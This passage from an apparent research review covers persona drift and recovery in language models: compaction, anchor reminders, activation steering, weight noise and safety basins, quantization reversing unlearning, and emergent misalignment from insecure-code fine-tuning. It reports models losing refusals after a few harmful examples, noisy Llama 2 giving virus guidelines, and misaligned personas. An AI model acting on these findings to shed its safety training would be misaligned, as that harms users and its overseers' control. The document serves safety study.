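To test compaction, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 answer the five programming questions at ten evenly spaced points in each of the 57 sessions, and before and after every compaction. Over 169 compactions, the drift gap changed by an average of −0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.074 to +0.019. The whole interval lies within ±0.08, the range the researchers had decided beforehand to treat as negligible. This is stronger evidence that compaction has little effect on the gap than a failure to find an effect would be, since that could just mean the data were noisy.

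But 0.08 is almost half of the drift that compaction had to undo, since Claude Sonnet 5's average gap was 0.165. The interval therefore rules out a full reset but not a partial one of that size. Whether the gap exists at all depends on the judge. Averages from five judge models ranged from −0.116 to +0.166, and the consensus of Claude Sonnet and GPT was indistinguishable from zero.

The single long session is a better test in one respect, because three of the four Claude models that the researchers followed through it had clear gaps. Over the first five compactions, their drift went up about as often as it went down. However, the readings came 100 steps after each compaction, and drift can set in much faster than that, so they would not distinguish a compaction that briefly restored a model's manner from one that did nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap grew from 0.04 at step 5 of the session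 to 0.68 at step 25, and Claude Haiku 4.5's grew from 0.24 at step 1 to 0.64 at step 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had a gap of 0.68 at step 1.

After this early jump, drift didn't grow steadily. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was 0.041 points smaller in the last third than in the first. This is the closest the data come to spontaneous recovery, but the change is tiny and the lower end of its confidence interval is 0.002. The main measurements gave the model a fixed length of session text, which could hide a slow build-up. When the researchers gave it the full text instead, the gap changed by +0.01 from beginning to end, though the interval (−0.17 to +0.18) is wide enough to include a change as large as the average gap.

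Another control suggests why compaction has so little effect. The researchers replaced the real session with a shuffled version of it, and then with an unrelated session, and the gap stayed within 0.02 of its original value both times. Almost any real agent work seems to shift a model's manner. After a compaction, the context still describes such work and soon fills up with more of it, so the cause of the drift remains. Compaction therefore removes particular instructions but does not reset the model's manner.

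### One inserted exchange

The researchers also tried a reminder, which they call an anchor, an exchange of about 78 tokens inserted once between the session and the question. The first part is a reminder that the model is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, continuity between sessions or opinions about its relationship with the user. The second part is an instruction to give bare one-line commands, with an example. The session stays in the context, so any return that follows is an assisted recovery.

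On nearly all 23 models, the anchor raised the score close to the maximum of 3. These are the averages for the four Claude models over the 12 points in the long session:

| Model | After filler text | After the session | After the session and the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 2.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 3.00 |
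| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 2.77 |

All four ended up well above their own scores after filler text. Claude Opus 4.1 hadn't drifted, because it spoke freely about its preferences even after filler, but the anchor still moved it by almost two points, overshooting its own default. The anchor tells the model that it has no preferences, and the questions then ask about them, so a high score may show only that the model follows instructions.

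Part of the reminder's effect doesn't come from its content. The researchers built placebos with the same four-message shape as the anchor but with nothing about identity or preferences. One asks for bare unit conversions (two kilometers becomes "2000"), and the others ask for note headings or short numbered lists. In ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, the average score was 1.54 with nothing inserted, 1.90 to 2.16 with the placebos, and 2.91 with the anchor. The placebos produced between a quarter and nearly half of the anchor's gain. Stating the instruction twice, once before the session and once right before the question, scored 2.99, so the anchor did no better than repeating the instruction.

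The anchor's effect on formatting doesn't seem to depend on the anchor's content. *ContextEcho* tests four strict output formats that the anchor never mentions, such as a table with an exact header. Claude Sonnet 5 followed them 82.1 percent of the time with nothing inserted, 90.2 percent with the anchor and 89.4 percent with the unit-conversion placebo, which is a few terse, orderly messages. Nearly all the failures were correct answers that the model had wrapped in unrequested code formatting.

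The placebo results are better understood as a mild form of assisted recovery than as evidence of a pull toward the trained assistant. The model's manner partly came back after messages that didn't ask for it, but the researchers had written the assistant's side of each exchange as well as the user's, so the placebos gave the model brief, businesslike replies to imitate.

The effect on manner lasted longer than the effect on formatting. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, all five answers still scored 3 after 20 more routine exchanges, and with Claude Sonnet 5 the anchor's effect on manner held up for about 100 more messages. The effect of restating the session's original goal, which the researchers tried for comparison, faded over the same span. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the formats 95 percent of the time right after the anchor but 85.4 percent of the time 100 messages later, close to its 82.1 percent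 without help. An agent that runs for thousands of steps would need such reminders repeatedly.

All of these results concern how models talk. Expressing a liking for Python does not make a model more willing to cause harm, and the researchers warn against using their scores to certify a model's alignment or rank models by safety. Answers to plain identity questions such as "Who are you?" hardly changed, with an average gap of 0.09 across six models that did drift on other questions.

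The scores also didn't follow the internal measure that Lu and colleagues proposed. In Qwen 3 32B, the researchers steered the activations back toward the assistant end of the Assistant Axis after a session had moved them away. The position on the axis recovered smoothly as the steering got stronger, but the judged manner got slightly worse. The experiment covered one model and steered at one layer, so it doesn't refute the axis, but it does mean that the internal measure can recover without the model's way of speaking recovering.

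## Recovery from disturbance inside the network: steering, noise and compression

Spontaneous recovery is easier to recognize when an experimenter disturbs the network directly, because the experimenter knows exactly how large the disturbance is and when it stops. This is rarely true of the pressure in a conversation.

### Restarts under steering

The closest test of this kind is by McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked five open-weight models 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, and pushed each model's activations toward an unrelated topic while it answered. To find directions that stand for topics, they used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into a large set of features, many with a recognizable subject such as cooking terms. For every token, the steering replaces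 the activations $h$ at one layer by

$$h \leftarrow h + b\,d$$

where $d$ is the feature's direction and $b$ the strength. They set $b$ separately for each feature so that the model's first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 on average from a judge model. Without steering, the models scored about 90.

Llama 3.3 70B sometimes broke off and started again while being steered. In one case, it was asked how to calculate probability while the steering pushed it toward body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The second was imperfect because the steering was still on, and it included a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics.

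The model restarted in 7.4 percent of 4,877 steered answers. The last attempt was better than the first in about half of those, so it recovered in 3.8 percent of all steered answers. The other four models, Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, recovered in less than 1 percent. There were no restarts in 7,892 answers without steering, so the steering evidently caused them. The sparse autoencoder doesn't seem to matter, since steering with directions computed from random Wikipedia articles gave a recovery rate of 3.6 percent. Recovery was most common at strengths slightly below the calibrated one. Much weaker steering hardly affected the answers, and much stronger steering produced repetitive nonsense.

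The 3.8 percent probably understates recovery. Some steered answers never left the topic, so they had nothing to recover from. The judge also counted only explicit restarts, and a model might return to the question without announcing it. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that looked for these silent recoveries, but a human rater gave an average of 3.3 out of 10 to the answers it had rated 8 or higher. They didn't use it, so the rate of silent recovery is unknown.

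### What triggers a restart, and what holds afterwards

A restart could mean that the model detects the disturbance in its own activations, or only that it detects from its own text that the answer is off topic. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers placed the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers at the start of a new answer and let Llama 3.3 70B continue without steering. It restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 percent of cases, and about 95 percent of these restarts improved the answer. With steering on throughout, it restarted in 2 to 3 percent of cases on the same questions, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

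The off-topic text alone can therefore cause a restart, and continued steering makes restarts rarer and less successful. The tendency to restart is weak, however. Even after steering had stopped and only the off-topic text remained, roughly nine in ten answers contained no explicit restart.

It is harder to explain how an answer stays on topic after a restart, since the steering continues. The researchers compared three conditions across 447 recoveries, using a simpler relevance score. Steered text with nothing before it scored 8.7, steered text that followed a clean, on-topic passage scored 30.4, and the model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement, and that the rest may come from the wording of the correction or from some internal mechanism. But the comparison favors the model's own text, because an episode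 counted as a recovery only if the last attempt beat the first, while the continuations of the clean passages were not selected for success. Part of the gap between those two scores may therefore be luck.

Nobody has found a way to completely remove the ability to recover. The researchers found 26 features whose activity differed between answers that matched their questions and answers shuffled onto the wrong questions. Setting these features to zero lowered the recovery rate from 3.8 to 2.8 percent, while doing the same to random features with similar activity gave a rate of 4.2 percent. About a quarter of the ability therefore depends on these features, and the rest must come from elsewhere. The researchers report that the effect carries over to 20 new questions, where the rate fell from 5.0 to 3.8 percent. With about 240 answers in each condition, that is a drop from 12 recoveries to 9,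 too few to confirm the effect.

Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track if the model noticed itself going off topic raised restarts from 7.4 to 31.7 percent and recoveries from 3.8 to 14.8 percent. Because the model was prompted to correct itself, this is assisted recovery. The instruction made the model try more often, but its attempts were no more successful. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction had the same effect.

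These results are evidence of a pull toward the post-trained assistant, which answers the question it was asked. But the pull is rare, partial, and limited to a disturbance that is easy to spot. The researchers steered toward concrete topics because, they say, models struggle to recognize abstract steering as abnormal. The novelist's assistant is in a harder situation, since unreserved praise for a chapter is an on-topic reply to a request for feedback. The researchers haven't tested steering toward dishonesty or harm. They point out that a model could also resist helpful steering, because it has no way to tell it from an attack.

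### The safety basin

Steering leaves the weights alone. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, instead added random noise to the weights of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, and measured how often the changed models still refused harmful requests. Their curve is

$$f(\alpha) = S(\theta + \alpha \hat d)$$

where $\theta$ are the original weights, $\hat d$ is a random direction, and $S$ is the percentage of harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. They scaled $\hat d$ to the size of the weights in each layer, so $\alpha = 0.25$ means a change a quarter as large as the weights themselves.

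The curve was flat around the original model, and all four models refused about as reliably there as before. Refusal collapsed almost at once beyond a certain distance. Peng and colleagues called the flat region the safety basin, and found a wider one in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 than in the 7-billion one. In one direction, Llama 2 7B at $\alpha = -0.25$ correctly solved an arithmetic problem about a startup's spending but also gave guidelines for creating a computer virus. At $\alpha = 0.25$ it refused the virus request but gave a confused answer to the arithmetic problem, and at $\pm 0.5$ it produced gibberish.

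Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that the model complies with 2 percent of harmful requests when $\alpha$ is between $-0.2$ and $0.2$, and with 90 percent outside that range. If a change to the weights moves the model to $\alpha = 0.15$, it is exactly as safe as before, but nothing moves it back to zero. The basin has a flat floor, unlike a bowl in which a ball rolls back to the bottom, and the weights of a deployed model don't move unless someone changes them. Even training that directly penalized compliance with harmful requests would not push $\alpha$ back toward zero, because the compliance rate is the same everywhere between $-0.2$ and $0.2$. In the recurrence used for conversations, $g$ would be zero across the floor.

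*AsFT* (2025) formally defines the basin as the region around the model where a harm score stays at or below a threshold, for changes of limited size in random directions. This definition also describes how much change the model can tolerate, not how it moves afterwards.

Tolerance still limits the effect of drift for a while. If each weight update were a random change of size 0.02, the changes would mostly be at right angles to one another, so the total distance would grow with the square root of their number and the model would reach the edge at 0.2 after about 100 updates. If every update pointed the same way, it would get there after 10. In both cases the refusal rate would stay at 2 percent until the edge, so someone who monitored only refusals would get no warning.

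### Directions that leave the basin quickly

Training doesn't move weights at random, and *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the direction of a weight change matters. For Qwen2.5-7B, a statistical test showed with 99 percent confidence that more than 90 percent of random directions left the safety score unchanged at a small noise level. A short move in the most damaging direction found by a search destroyed all the abilities tested.

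Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. Training on data similar to the original data behaved like a random direction. Training on a general instruction dataset gave a narrower region with steeper sides, and ten steps of training on harmful examples quickly broke refusal while leaving mathematics and coding intact. This agrees with earlier work by Peng and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning Llama 2 on ten harmful examples raised its rate of harmful compliance from 0.2 to 85.2 percent. The model stayed in the basin when they fine-tuned it on 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones.

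The two papers disagree about whether the basin is specific to safety. Peng and colleagues found that scores on knowledge and mathematics questions changed gradually as the noise increased, whereas Chen and colleagues found flat regions for these abilities too. The scoring method may explain the difference, since Chen and colleagues also got smooth curves when they scored the probabilities the model assigned instead of its finished answers. The model's confidence therefore shifts inside the basin while its answers stay the same, so a measure based on probabilities might detect drift before refusals fail.

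Chen and colleagues describe pretraining as creating a broad basin for basic language ability, with later training adding narrower ones for safety, mathematics and coding. A model that noise pushes out of the safety basin but not the broad one stays fluent but stops refusing, as Llama 2 did at $\alpha = -0.25$. In that respect it resembles the pretrained model. But random noise carries no information about the earlier weights, so it is better described as damaging the later training than as pulling the model back toward pretraining.

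### When a small change restores an earlier state

In one experiment, adding a little noise to a model's weights restored refusals that jailbreaks had suppressed. Peng and colleagues tested Llama 2 on six jailbreak prompts that other researchers' attack programs had generated for this model, and four of them worked. Some slightly noisy versions of the model resisted these prompts much better than the original did, probably because the attacks were tuned to the original's exact weights. The evidence comes from only six prompts, and the researchers note that an attacker could tune prompts against several noisy versions at once.

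Developers sometimes use unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose particular content, such as copyrighted text or hazardous knowledge. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that quantizing an unlearned model, which means rounding each weight to one of a small number of values to save memory, can bring the removed knowledge back.

Quantization can reverse unlearning through rounding. Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both round to 0.5, so the change disappears. If this happens to nearly all the weights, the quantized unlearned model is almost identical to a quantized copy of the model from before unlearning. Quantization then brings back the post-trained model, not the pretrained one. In this report's terms, this is a reset, because rounding deletes the change that caused the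 forgetting.

*QUAIL* (2026) states that the forgotten knowledge returns with high probability if most weights changed by less than half the distance $\Delta$ between allowed values. That condition looks too loose. If a weight starts at a random point between two rounding boundaries and changes by $\delta$, it crosses a boundary with probability $|\delta|/\Delta$. Changes just under half of $\Delta$ would therefore give nearly half the weights a different rounded value, which could well preserve the forgetting. The argument works when the changes are much smaller than $\Delta$. It also suggests that precision matters because 4-bit storage has one-sixteenth as many values as 8-bit storage and so erases larger changes.

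Compression doesn't always bring unlearned knowledge back. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* found that training with a larger learning rate, which changes the weights more, showed promise in preventing the return but could make the model worse at other things. *KUDA* (2026) describes an unlearning method whose effects largely survived storage at 8 and 4 bits, with some loss of general ability at 4 bits. The rounding argument isn't specific to knowledge, though. If the developer of the novelist's assistant removed its flattery with light fine-tuning and then shipped a compressed version, the flattery could come back in the same way.

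### Steering with a direction from the aligned model

Steering can also push a model back toward good behavior. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tried this on a Llama 3.3 70B that they had made emergently misaligned, meaning that narrow fine-tuning on risky financial data led to broadly bad behavior. They took the steering direction from the original, aligned model. In 50 scenarios, they had that model play a role in which it had made a mistake, and instructed it either to admit the mistake or to deflect. They used a simple classifier to find the direction that best separated the activations of honest and dishonest answers, and the boundary between them.

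The steering acts only on tokens on the dishonest side of the boundary. One version moves them to a fixed target on the honest side. The other reflects them across the boundary:

$$h \leftarrow h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,\hat v \quad \text{if } \rho < m$$

where $\hat v$ is the honesty direction, $\rho$ the token's position along it and $m$ the boundary. With $\alpha = 1$ this gives a mirror image. The researchers' chosen setting for honesty was 4, so a token one unit below the boundary ends up seven units above it. This is a much harder push than activation capping, which only raises activations to a normal level.

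| Llama 3.3 70B | Misaligned answers | Average alignment (0–100) | Honesty on the MASK benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, aligned | 0.0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| After the harmful fine-tuning | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| Steered to a fixed target | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| Steered by reflection | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

The recovery was partial and assisted by steering, which removed between two fifths and half of the misaligned answers and restored less than a third of the lost average alignment. An honesty direction may not be able to do more, because honesty is only one part of alignment and a model can give reckless advice without lying.

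On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the steered misaligned model was more honest than the original aligned model. When Herbster and colleagues applied the same two methods to the aligned model, its score rose to 81.2 and 75.5 percent, almost the same levels as in the misaligned one. Each method therefore seems to bring honesty to about the same level wherever the model starts, rather than restore the original disposition. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the fixed-target method lowered the aligned model's accuracy from 82.2 to 65.8 percent, while reflection lowered it only to 78.9 percent.

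The honesty direction from before the harmful fine-tuning still works afterward. Herbster and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning did not rotate the direction, but the old one could still have much of its effect if the direction had rotated somewhat. Even so, a developer who kept a trusted copy of a model could apparently use it to correct a later, damaged version. The correction would have to stay on, because it leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and the misaligned model would return without it.

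## Why further fine-tuning may return a model to its pretraining: the elasticity theory

If a model's weights contain a pull toward earlier behavior, it should show up when the model is trained further. Ji and colleagues argue that such a pull exists and that it leads back to the pretraining distribution. Their paper, which won a best paper award at ACL 2025, contains a theorem and experiments. The experiments use mostly small models and a few datasets, so the case for expecting the same result with other models and datasets depends on the theorem.

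Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on an alignment dataset, meaning examples of the behavior the developer wants. Ji and colleagues call the model elastic if a simple procedure and a much smaller dataset can bring it back to within a fixed distance of where it started. The definition doesn't require the model to move back by itself. They divide elasticity into resistance, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original distribution, and rebound, the tendency of a more thoroughly aligned model to return faster when trained in the opposite direction.

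### Prediction as compression

The theorem measures how well a model has learned a dataset by the size of the file the model could compress it into. A program can use the model's predictions to store a text, with fewer bits for tokens the model thought more likely. A token that the model gave a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, and in general a token with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. Pretraining minimizes the average number of bits per token, so a lower training loss on a dataset means a smaller compressed file.

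To make the calculation possible, Ji and colleagues treat every text as a string of zeros and ones, and a dataset as a tree that branches one way for 0 and the other way for 1. The weight of a branch is the share of the dataset that passes through it. If the dataset consists of the strings 00, 00, 01 and 10, the first branch for 0 has weight 3/4 and the path 00 has weight 1/2. They also assume that a model captures these weights exactly down to some depth and nothing below it, and that larger models reach a greater depth. Each path down to that depth ends in a leaf, and common leaves get shorter codes than rare ones.

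The model learns its datasets as one pool, so the probability it gives a leaf is the average of that leaf's probabilities in each dataset, weighted by dataset size. Suppose the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, and a leaf that stands for candid criticism of the novelist's chapter has a probability of 0.01 in the pretraining data and 0.5 in the alignment data. The pooled probability is $(10{,}000 \times 0.01 + 0.5)/10{,}001$, or 0.01005. Encoding the candid answer then takes 6.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for a model that had learned only the alignment data.

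Some datasets are easier to compress than others, so Ji and colleagues subtract $\log M$ from the code length. Here $M$ is the number of leaves, and $\log M$ is the code length for a model that treats all leaves as equally likely. With 1,024 leaves, $\log M$ is 10 bits, so an average code length of 6 bits gives a normalized compression rate of −4. Lower values mean better compression.

### The theorem and the springs

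Let $\gamma_1$ be the normalized rate for the pretraining data and $\gamma_2$ the rate for the alignment data. The pretraining data is $k$ times as large as the alignment data. A developer now adds a new dataset that is $l$ times as large as the alignment data, with $l$ much smaller than 1. The theorem states that

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(-k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad \frac{d\gamma_1}{dl} < 0, \qquad \frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} > 0$$

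where $\Theta$ means equal up to a constant factor. As the new data comes in, the model compresses the pretraining data slightly better and the alignment data worse, and the second change is about $k$ times as large as the first. With $k = 10{,}000$, any gain on the pretraining data comes with a loss on the alignment data about 10,000 times as large.

The factor $k$ follows from the pooling, and there is a short way to derive it. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be the weights that the pretraining, alignment and new data put on a leaf, scaled so that each averages 1. Like Ji and colleagues, assume that these weights are independent of one another. The pooled weight is $(kx_1 + x_2 + lx_3)/(k + 1 + l)$, and $\gamma_j$ is the average of $-x_j$ times its logarithm. At $l = 0$, the derivative is

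$$\frac{d\gamma_j}{dl} = \frac{1}{k+1} - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_j}{kx_1 + x_2}\right]$$

The first term is the loss from dilution, because the new data takes a share of the model's probability. The second is the part of that loss a dataset recovers because the new data also puts some probability on its leaves. If we multiply the equation for the pretraining data by $k$ and add the equation for the alignment data, the first terms add up to 1, and so do the expectations. The total is therefore zero, so $d\gamma_2/dl = -k\,d\gamma_1/dl$.

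Ji and colleagues use a longer derivation to reach this ratio. They assume that the weights follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few leaves have much of the total weight. They call this assumption the main limitation of their theory, but the ratio holds without it.

The elasticity theory uses an analogy with two springs joined end to end. Pulling on the pair applies the same force to both, and each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness. If one is 10,000 times as stiff as the other, a pull that stretches the weak spring by 10 centimeters stretches the stiff one by a hundredth of a millimeter. In the analogy, a dataset's size is the stiffness, and the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset is the stretch. But a spring contracts when the pulling stops, whereas a model stays where its last training left it. The analogy therefore describes which dataset's fit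 changes more under a disturbance, and gives no reason to expect a return once the disturbance ends.

### The direction and size of the change

The ratio is correct, but the direction of the change looks wrong. If $k = 10$ and each dataset puts a weight of either 0.5 or 1.5 on a leaf, with equal chance, the derivative is +0.002 for the pretraining data and −0.020 for the alignment data. The second number is ten times the first in size, as the theorem requires, but its sign means that the alignment data gets shorter codes. The same holds for any large $k$. Alignment data unrelated to the pretraining data often falls on leaves that pretraining made improbable, which have long codes. Unrelated new data puts a little probability on these leaves, which shortens their codes.

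The proof in the July 2025 version gets the opposite sign because it replaces $kx_1 + x_2$ with $kx_1$ in a denominator, and the part it drops is as large as the answer. In an earlier version, the proof gave the normalized rate the reverse sign, so larger values meant better compression, but the text treated smaller values as better. That version's calculation also made the alignment data easier to compress, but the text misinterpreted this as a loss. In the July 2025 version, the definition does make smaller values better, but the theorem now depends on the sign error in the proof.

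The size of the change is a bigger problem for the theory, whatever its sign. By the paper's formula, the alignment rate changes by about $1/(k+1)$ per unit of $l$. With $k = 10{,}000$ and a new dataset 1 percent as large as the alignment data, the average code changes by about a millionth of a nat (one nat is 1.44 bits). If the developer doubles the pretraining data, $k$ doubles but this change halves. The ratio of this change to the change in the pretraining data's code grows only because the latter shrinks even more. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that more pretraining makes alignment easier to undo.

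The change is so small because a model trained on the pooled data has almost no alignment to lose. In the novelist's example, it gives the candid answer a probability of 0.01005, compared with 0.01 without any alignment data. A real assistant was trained on the alignment data last and may give that answer a probability of 0.5. How fast further training lowers that probability depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the direction in which the new data pushes the model. The theorem includes none of these.

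The factor $k$ also depends on the datasets sharing the same leaves. Post-training dialogues usually have a format that ordinary text lacks, so many of them would be on separate branches of the tree. If the three datasets shared no leaves, adding new data would lengthen the codes for the pretraining and alignment data at the same rate, $1/(k+1+l)$, and the ratio would be 1. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's independence condition is hard to meet because real datasets often share features.

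### Training backward and forward

The experiments can still show a real effect that the theorem doesn't explain. To test resistance, Ji and colleagues split a dataset into three equal parts, fine-tuned pretrained models on one part after another, and saved a copy after each. Each copy then answered prompts kept out of training, and the answers became new training data. Training a copy on a later copy's answers moves it forward, and training it on an earlier copy's answers moves it back. They used Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, with one dataset each for following instructions, truthfulness and safety.

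Training from the second copy back to the first gave a lower loss than training from the first to the second in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, the instruction dataset, the loss was 0.1589 backward and 0.2018 forward. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721 for the same model on the truthfulness data.

A lower loss might only mean that the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers, since a model's loss can't fall below the inherent unpredictability of the text. KL divergence doesn't have this problem, because it is zero whenever a model matches its target. For Llama 2 7B, Ji and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the first two copies, which was 0.28 backward and 0.46 forward, so predictable answers probably don't explain the whole difference.

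They also argue that ordinary transfer learning, in which a model learns a task faster if it already knows a similar one, can't explain the results. Transfer learning predicts that the second copy should learn the third copy's answers more easily than the first does, because it has seen more of the dataset, and they say the Alpaca results don't show this. But the second copy had a lower loss than the first in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, including one of the three on Alpaca. So transfer learning fits most of the forward results, but it doesn't explain why going back was easier.

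The backward runs also ended at an earlier stage of fine-tuning, still some way from the pretrained model. The results show that undoing the latest part of a fine-tuning run is easier than continuing it. The rebound experiments examine a return to pretraining.

### The best-trained models fall fastest

Ji and colleagues used two pairs of opposite datasets, one of positive and negative film reviews from IMDb and the other of safe and unsafe answers from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive or safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones. Another model scored the outputs for sentiment or safety.

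Models that had seen more positive examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster during the negative training and ended worse than the others'. The decline then slowed and leveled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast decline to rebound, because the model is far from its pretraining distribution, and the slow decline to resistance, because the model is close to it again.

In a further test, they measured each model's KL divergence from its pretrained version after the safe training, then counted how many unsafe examples it took to bring the divergence below 0.01.

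| Safe examples | Llama 2 7B: KL after safe training | Llama 2 7B: unsafe examples to return | Gemma 2B: KL after safe training | Gemma 2B: unsafe examples to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 961 | 0.18 | 923 |
| 2,000 | 0.22 | 844 | 0.21 | 853 |
| 5,000 | 0.26 | 801 | 0.24 | 709 |
| 10,000 | 0.27 | 729 | 0.25 | 598 |

In the paper's most persuasive results, ten times as much safety training moved Llama 2 only about 30 percent further from its pretrained version, and fewer unsafe examples then brought it back. After training on 10,000 safe examples, the return took about 7 percent as much data as the safety training, which fits the definition of elasticity. The result for 1,000 safe examples doesn't fit, because the return took almost as much data as the safety training.

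A simple pull toward pretraining can't explain why the better-trained models needed less fine-tuning to revert. In the recurrence used for conversations, a model that starts further from its resting point moves back faster, but it never overtakes one that started closer. The better-trained models may have needed less because the safe and unsafe examples share a format and a subject, so more practice on the safe ones leaves less to learn from the unsafe ones.

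The table also doesn't show that the models would stay near their pretrained versions. A model moving from safe to unsafe behavior might pass close to the pretrained model, which shows both kinds of behavior, and the researchers stopped counting when it got there. The fact that the scores level off is better evidence that the models settle, although a score can also level off because it has little room left to fall.

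The early fall was steeper for Qwen models with 7 billion parameters than for those with 4 or 0.5 billion, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 showed the effect too. The fall also got steeper with more pretraining across versions of TinyLlama saved after 0.1 to 3 trillion tokens. At 0.1 trillion, further negative data hardly changed how positive the output was, and Ji and colleagues place the threshold for a noticeable effect between 0.1 and 0.5 trillion. They consider the trend consistent with their theorem, but the theorem's formula implies that the alignment data should lose less as pretraining grows. The effect also appeared with four other training methods based on human or model preferences.

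When they reversed the order and trained first on negative reviews and then on positive ones, the models that had learned most from the negative reviews again changed fastest. Rebound therefore isn't specific to safety or good behavior. Bad habits from a short fine-tuning run may be just as easy to undo as good ones, though how much corrective training that takes is a separate question.

### What kind of return this is

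In all of these experiments, the new data pushed the model in a chosen direction. A model trained to write positive reviews and then trained on negative ones becomes less positive because it learns from the negative reviews. The return toward the pretrained model in these experiments is an assisted recovery, since the unsafe or negative examples push the model there. The results show that post-training is easy to reverse on purpose, which matters most for models whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

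The theorem concerns a stronger claim, that a model reverts when someone trains it on anything else, because its new dataset is unrelated to both earlier ones. Testing this claim on the novelist's assistant would mean training it on invoices and checking whether that undoes its earlier training for candor and brings it closer to the pretrained model. The rebound experiments instead did the equivalent of following the candor training with examples of flattery.

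The kind of new data seems to matter as well as the amount. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2026) links the loss of safety to similarity between the fine-tuning data and the original safety-training data. Models were more robust when the similarity was low, with harmfulness scores up to 10.33 percent lower. The elasticity theorem can't represent this effect because it assumes unrelated datasets and lets only their sizes vary. If the finding holds generally, fine-tuning the novelist's assistant on invoices would be one of the milder disturbances.

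### Eroded assistant or strengthened persona

Elasticity also suggests an explanation for emergent misalignment. In the original experiments, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned assistants on code with security holes, and some then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The fine-tuning might have worn away the safety training so that pretrained behavior came through, which researchers call erosion. Or it might have strengthened a particular harmful character that the model learned in pretraining, which they call amplification.

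In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) argues that training on insecure code erodes a model's alignment. He compared the pretrained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the assistant version, and the assistant after training on insecure code. In one example, a user asks the model for a wish and the reply is about killing dangerous humans. The pretrained and insecure-code models gave this reply similar probabilities, while the assistant gave it a much lower one. After "I wish I could", the assistant favored words such as "help", while the other two spread their predictions over more words, including "control" and "erase". He reports that the pattern holds across datasets.

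Giordani also looked at gradients, the directions in which each training example would push the weights. Betley and colleagues had used a second dataset in which the user asks for the same insecure code for educational purposes, and training on it didn't cause broad misalignment. Giordani found that the gradients from the two datasets were often unrelated or pointed in opposite directions. He takes this as a sign that the original insecure-code dataset actively pushes against alignment, although he says it isn't definitive causal proof.

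The opposition may come partly from the method, because he subtracted the mean from the gradients before comparing them. For example, two groups of numbers centered on 11 and 9 are both large and positive, but subtracting the overall mean of 10 centers them on +1 and −1, so they look like opposites. The probabilities are also ambiguous, because a model with a strengthened harmful character would also give harmful replies a higher probability. A match with the pretrained model on such replies therefore fits both accounts.

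Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, tried to separate a misaligned persona from the erosion of alignment. In general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, they found a persona direction by subtracting the average activations during aligned answers from those during misaligned ones. They then measured how far fine-tuning moved a model along this direction and along a second one representing erosion. The two directions were nearly at right angles. Fine-tuning moved models far along the erosion direction, but only movement along the persona direction was specific to emergent misalignment.

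They then tested whether the persona direction causes the behavior by taking it from one model and adding it to another that shared only its pretraining. This made 2.83 percent of the second model's answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1 percent for random directions. Removing the direction from a model that had learned to give openly harmful advice cut its misaligned answers from 21 to 10 percent. The transfer between models suggests that the harmful character already exists after pretraining, which fits the account by Marks and colleagues.

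The comparison of training methods is the strongest evidence against a pure return to pretraining. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with low-rank LoRA, which trains a very small add-on, and with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. After LoRA, 3.4 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with only 0.3 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, which also moved the model slightly away from the persona. The pretraining and the amount of new data were the same for both methods, so a theory based only on dataset sizes would predict the same loss of alignment.

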